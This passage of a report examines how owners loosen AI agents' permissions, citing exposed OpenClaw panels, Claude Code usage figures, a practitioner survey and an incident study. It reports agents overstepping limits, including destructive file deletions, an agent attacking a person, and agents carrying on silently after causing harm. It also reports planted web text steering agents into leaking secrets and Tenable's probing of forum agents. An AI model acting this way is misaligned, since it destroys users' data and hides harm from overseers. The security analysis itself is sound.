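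A stricter default would help owners who never open the settings. It would help less if most owners loosened it within a week, and there is a good deal of evidence that many people loosen strict defaults.

### Control panels on the public internet

By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for owners who want to connect from elsewhere. Many owners put the control panel directly on the internet instead.

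Published counts of these panels vary widely. Besides Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, two security companies ran their own scans early in the year. Hunt.io described its methods in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026). SecurityScorecard kept a running count, which it discusses in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. News reports cite figures from that count at different times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 40,214, and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gives over 135,000.

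| Scan | Date in 2026 | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Pages titled with either of OpenClaw's two earlier names |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 3 February | About 17,500 | Pages titled with any of its three names |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 3 February | 8,260 | Matching web headers, on two ports only |
| SecurityScorecard, first day | Early February | 40,214 | Installations, at 28,663 internet addresses |
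| SecurityScorecard, live count | February | Over 135,000 | Installations |

Some of the variation in these counts comes from differences in method. Fewer than half of the panels Hunt.io found were on OpenClaw's default port (a port is a numbered entry point on a machine), so a scan limited to default ports misses the rest. Censys searched for "Clawdbot" and "Moltbot" but not "OpenClaw", the name on 8.8% of the panels in Hunt.io's data. One address can also host several installations, which is why SecurityScorecard's two first-day figures differ.

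Growth probably explains much of the remaining difference. Censys's count rose from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, and SecurityScorecard said its own count kept rising as more people adopted the software. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, by fanweixiao, summarizes a public list that gives an even higher figure, 605,904. That figure deserves little weight because the summary is undated and promotes a company that sells secure hosting for agents.

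Estimates of how many panels had known flaws also conflict. SecurityScorecard's article gives 35.4%, while Infosecurity Magazine attributes 63% to the company. The lower figure may cover only flaws that let an attacker run code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports 12,812 installations with such flaws, which would be 32% of the first-day count.

Censys found that most exposed panels still asked for a token before showing anything. This helps reconcile the scans with Brian Krebs's March report, which found only hundreds of panels leaking their configuration. A token gives much less protection if the owner chose a weak one or a software flaw lets someone bypass it.

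The scans also provide little information about owners like Ruth. Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses and found that 98.6% belonged to commercial hosting companies, so most of these owners had rented a server, presumably to reach their agent from elsewhere. Someone who rents an empty server for an agent may have been careful about its other permissions. Scans also miss panels that owners have hidden properly, so these counts can't be used to calculate what share of owners expose theirs.

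### What Claude Code users allow

The best figures on permission settings come from coding. Until August, Anthropic's Claude Code asked most users before it ran a command that they hadn't already allowed, so anyone who wanted fewer prompts had to loosen the settings. Anthropic reports how many had done so by June 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt.
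- 5% had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python.
- 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

As with OpenClaw's allowlist, a rule that allows Python allows almost anything. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that broad. The share of users with a handwritten rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

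Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. People probably become more trusting with practice. But those who dislike working this way may also stop using the tool, in which case the experienced users were more trusting from the start.

The figures also don't distinguish sessions in a disposable container from sessions on a laptop with SSH keys, where bypassing the checks is much more dangerous. Anthropic published the June numbers to argue for its automated reviewer, which it was about to make the default. When on, that reviewer ignores the broadest permission rules because they would let most commands skip review.

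People say they are more careful than they appear to be from these numbers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

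Self-reports like these are probably too favorable. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved the planted dangerous command. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and a survey about permissions may also attract people who already think about them.

The answers about limits are more informative. Of the practitioners, 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data, 58.9% would never give it email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. More than half would therefore refuse to allow what many people get a personal agent to do. Ruth connected her email first, so the practitioners' habits may be a poor guide to hers.

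Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to allow read-only access. That preference makes sense for code, where people mostly worry about an agent changing or deleting something, but it is dangerous on a forum. An agent that can both read its owner's notes and post can publish those notes without changing any files.

### Why people widen permissions

Interruptions are the most obvious reason. One practitioner complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which removed the benefit of a fast agent. Another said there was no way to go through all the requests.

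The consequences appear in Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an analysis of 290 public reports about coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them somebody had suffered confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrating any effect. Zhong and colleagues assigned causes, which could overlap:

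| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action | 130 | Deleting files when asked to archive them |
| The model didn't follow an instruction | 56 | The instruction disappeared when the program shortened a long conversation |
| Planted text steered the model | 21 | A web page made the agent leak secrets |
| A technical safeguard failed | 147 | A block on one delete command didn't stop another |
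| Fixed permissions were too loose or too strict | 130 | The agent could overwrite anything in the project |
| The user had approved everything in advance | 80 | A mode that skips all prompts |
| The approval prompt was uninformative | 31 | A routine-looking command that ran a hidden script |

The 80 reports involving automatic approval don't show that it makes damage more likely. They make up 28% of all the reports, and between 20% and 40% of Claude Code sessions used automatic approval, so a similar share of reports would be unsurprising even if approval prompts prevented no damage. The comparison is rough, because the reports cover 13 different programs and people don't report every accident, but it fits the evidence that people approve most dangerous commands when a program asks.

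People have little reason to read permission prompts if reading them doesn't help tell good requests from bad ones. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", an ordinary command for installing software. Approving it lets any code in setup.py run, but the prompt doesn't show that code.

Users can end up granting more permission than a task needs when the agent doesn't offer a narrower option. In one example, a user asks OpenAI's Codex to replace a word in a single file. Codex displays a long command and offers to stop asking for approval of "sed -i", which edits files in place. By accepting, the user also approves the command for other files.

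Sandboxes can cause the same problem. If a sandbox blocks a legitimate test, the program may offer to rerun it outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some people turn the sandbox off. People may also disable a protection for one task and not restore it. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

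Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that avoids many of these choices. It keeps an agent's changes separate until the user reviews them at the end, and prompts the user during the work only when the agent tries to open something sensitive. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. YoloFS would help Ruth much more with code than with Moltbook, because a file system can't withdraw a comment once the forum has received it.

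**Uneventful use** builds trust faster than it should. In the practitioner survey, 57.0% were more willing to grant permissions to a tool or company they trusted from experience or reputation. But suppose an agent seriously oversteps in one task out of 100. The chance that an owner sees no trouble in her first 50 tasks is

0.99^50 ≈ 61%.

Most owners of this agent would therefore have a clean record to point to when they decided to widen its access. Summer Yue's agent also had a clean record when she moved it from a test inbox to her full one.

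A record with no reported incidents may also mean that nobody noticed the harm. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened. Good behavior on ordinary tasks is also weak evidence of how an agent will respond to a hostile post it hasn't seen before.

Most of the surveyed practitioners (82.2%) were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment, which is sensible because a mistake there does less harm. Problems arise when an owner learns to trust an agent in that environment and then gives it the same freedom on her own laptop.

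### What is known about forum agents

None of the settings data above comes from agents on a forum. Claude Code users and the surveyed practitioners are mostly software developers who can check the result, so they are only a proxy for people who own agents on Moltbook.

Moltbook's public pages show what agents write, but not which tools or accounts they have. The security company Tenable tried to find out more by posting on the site. Its *Undercover on Moltbook* describes how a researcher asked agents for simple information about their computers and tried to get them to run a command. The attempts had "minimal success", though some agents gave information. The others may have refused, lacked the necessary tools or never read the posts. Some may have been people, since Tenable found no easy way to tell real agents from spam bots and humans.

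Owners set permissions differently in individual cases. The owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had given it a virtual machine and its own accounts. Jack Luo's agent had enough freedom to open a dating profile that nobody had specifically requested. The apparent keys and passwords on Moltbook suggest that at least some agents could read secrets and post without review.

Broad command access is probably at least as common among OpenClaw owners on Moltbook as among Claude Code users. OpenClaw owners get approval prompts only if they set them up, whereas Claude Code users get them by default. A forum agent also works on a schedule, often while its owner is asleep, so a prompt would stop it until morning. Its owner therefore has a stronger reason to approve everything in advance than a programmer at the keyboard does.

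It is much harder to estimate how many of these agents could do serious damage. Many Moltbook accounts probably have no mailbox or wallet attached. An agent that can run any command on an empty rented server puts little at risk beyond its own keys and the server itself. On Ruth's laptop, an agent with the same permission can reach her clients' code.

If Ruth is like most of the people in these studies, she will eventually loosen any limit that keeps interrupting her. A separate forum agent with no mail tool interrupts her less, because it never asks for permission to read her mail.
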